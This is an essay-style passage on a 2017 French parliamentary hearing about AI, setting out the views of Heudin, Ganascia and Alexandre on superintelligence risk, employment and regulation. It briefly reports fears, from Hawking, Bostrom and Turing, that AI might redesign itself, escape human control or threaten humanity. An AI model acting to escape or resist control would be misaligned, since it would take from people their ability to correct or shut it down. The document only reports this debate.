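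Some philosophers would disagree about pain. They define it as any state that results from damage, disrupts a creature's other plans and drives it to avoid further damage, so a machine in such a state would be in pain whatever it was made of. Their critics answer that a machine could be in that state and feel nothing. Heudin did not enter this dispute, and he did not need to settle it to discuss risk, because an AI could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything about it, just as a trading program can ruin its owner without greed.

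### Is the fear a product of the cinema?

Heudin told parliament that the public gets most of its information about AI from American blockbusters, which give a distorted and very alarmist picture. He said the reality in the laboratory was "much more laborious". He had written almost the same thing in the summary of a lecture in June 2012. By 2017 he was giving nearly one talk a week to reassure people, and he was a regular guest on *La Tête au carré*, a science programme on the public radio station France Inter.

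Cinema has certainly supplied the images, but it did not create the worry, which the mathematician Alan Turing had already expressed in 1951. "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do," he warned, in a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes at length in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* Turing considered switching off the power at strategic moments, but thought that people would still feel greatly humbled. Some AI researchers share the worry. *Superintelligence FAQ* cites Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, who wanted his field to make the risks of superintelligence a central concern.

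Experts had disagreed publicly about this a little earlier. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. For *Artificial intelligence*, a report for the news agency AFP, Ingham and Mollard (2014) asked researchers for their reactions, but they did not quote Heudin. Bostrom thought machines would eventually surpass biological intelligence and that the transition would bring significant existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui said she had been giving the same warning for years. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning, did not expect full AI in his lifetime.

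Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher in Paris who spoke at the same parliamentary hearing as Heudin, called Hawking's warning "over the top" and said that no data supported it. The publisher's description of his later book on the subject, *Le mythe de la singularité*, presents belief in the singularity as a new millenarianism, a modern form of the belief that the world is about to end or be transformed. According to La Vie des idées (2018), the book refutes the fear that AI will escape human control. Ganascia was still debating the prospect of general AI on the radio in February 2025 (Sorbonne Université, *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast*, 2025).

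Ganascia and Heudin reached similar conclusions, Ganascia by asking Hawking for evidence and Heudin by pointing to obstacles. Ganascia's demand is reasonable against anyone who claims to know that disaster is coming. It has less force against Bostrom's claim that the risk is significant, because nobody can have data about a machine that does not exist yet, and by the time anyone had the data, it might be too late to use them.

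### Jobs, taxes and Laurent Alexandre

Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who had founded the health website Doctissimo, spoke at the 2017 hearing. His view of superintelligence was close to Heudin's. In the Assemblée nationale's copy of the transcript, Alexandre says that he doesn't expect strong AI for several centuries. He then weakens his own forecast by recalling a specialist who predicted in 1997 that computers would need one or two hundred years to master Go, when in fact they needed nineteen.

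Alexandre was mainly concerned about work. He argued that AI would soon cost almost nothing, and that when a good becomes free, its substitutes lose value while its complements gain it. If a program reads scans for free, a person who can only read scans becomes less valuable, but a doctor who decides what to do about them may become more valuable. He predicted that AI would outperform radiologists at every kind of examination before 2030, and that by 2050 everybody who did not complement AI in this way would be unemployed or in a subsidised job.

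Heudin doubted that AI threatened employment at all. He pointed out that the countries with the most robots had the lowest unemployment, although he admitted that this was only a correlation. It is weak evidence, because a country whose factories export a lot may have both many robots and many jobs. The robots in those statistics also mostly replaced manual labour, whereas Alexandre had just argued that AI without a body could replace highly qualified people. Heudin's stronger argument was that AI's main effect is to change the content of more and more occupations, which a count of jobs destroyed and created doesn't measure.

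They also disagreed about France. Alexandre called it a third-world country in AI, and Heudin answered that French research was first-rate even though Yann LeCun, its best-known figure, had gone to Facebook. When Ponce also protested, Alexandre explained that he meant the balance of trade. He and Heudin were therefore partly arguing about different things, since a country can have excellent researchers and still buy nearly all its AI abroad.

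Heudin and Alexandre both wanted better education, and neither wanted a society without work. Baillie had described a future in which robots do the unpleasant jobs and a decent universal income leaves people free to choose their activities. Alexandre thought a universal income suicidal. Heudin called the leisure society an old demon that goes back to the Greeks, and said that work gives people structure. He wanted AI to be a "third hemisphere" of the brain that helps people with problems too complex for the other two. Baillie's best reply is that structure can also come from sport, art or caring for the old, and that a cleaner who would quit after winning the lottery is poor evidence that work is good for people.

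Heudin said little about regulation, except that a new tax was not the solution because it would hold back French companies. That is a fair objection to a tax that only France imposes, but the training he asked for also costs money, and he did not say who should pay for it. Alexandre went further and called for international regulation. OPECST has since moved in that direction. Its 2024 report, by Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, examined about ten plans for governing AI worldwide and made 18 recommendations. The office held another public hearing, *Où va l'IA ?*, on 2 April 2026. Its president opened the hearing by saying that the advances were sometimes dizzying.
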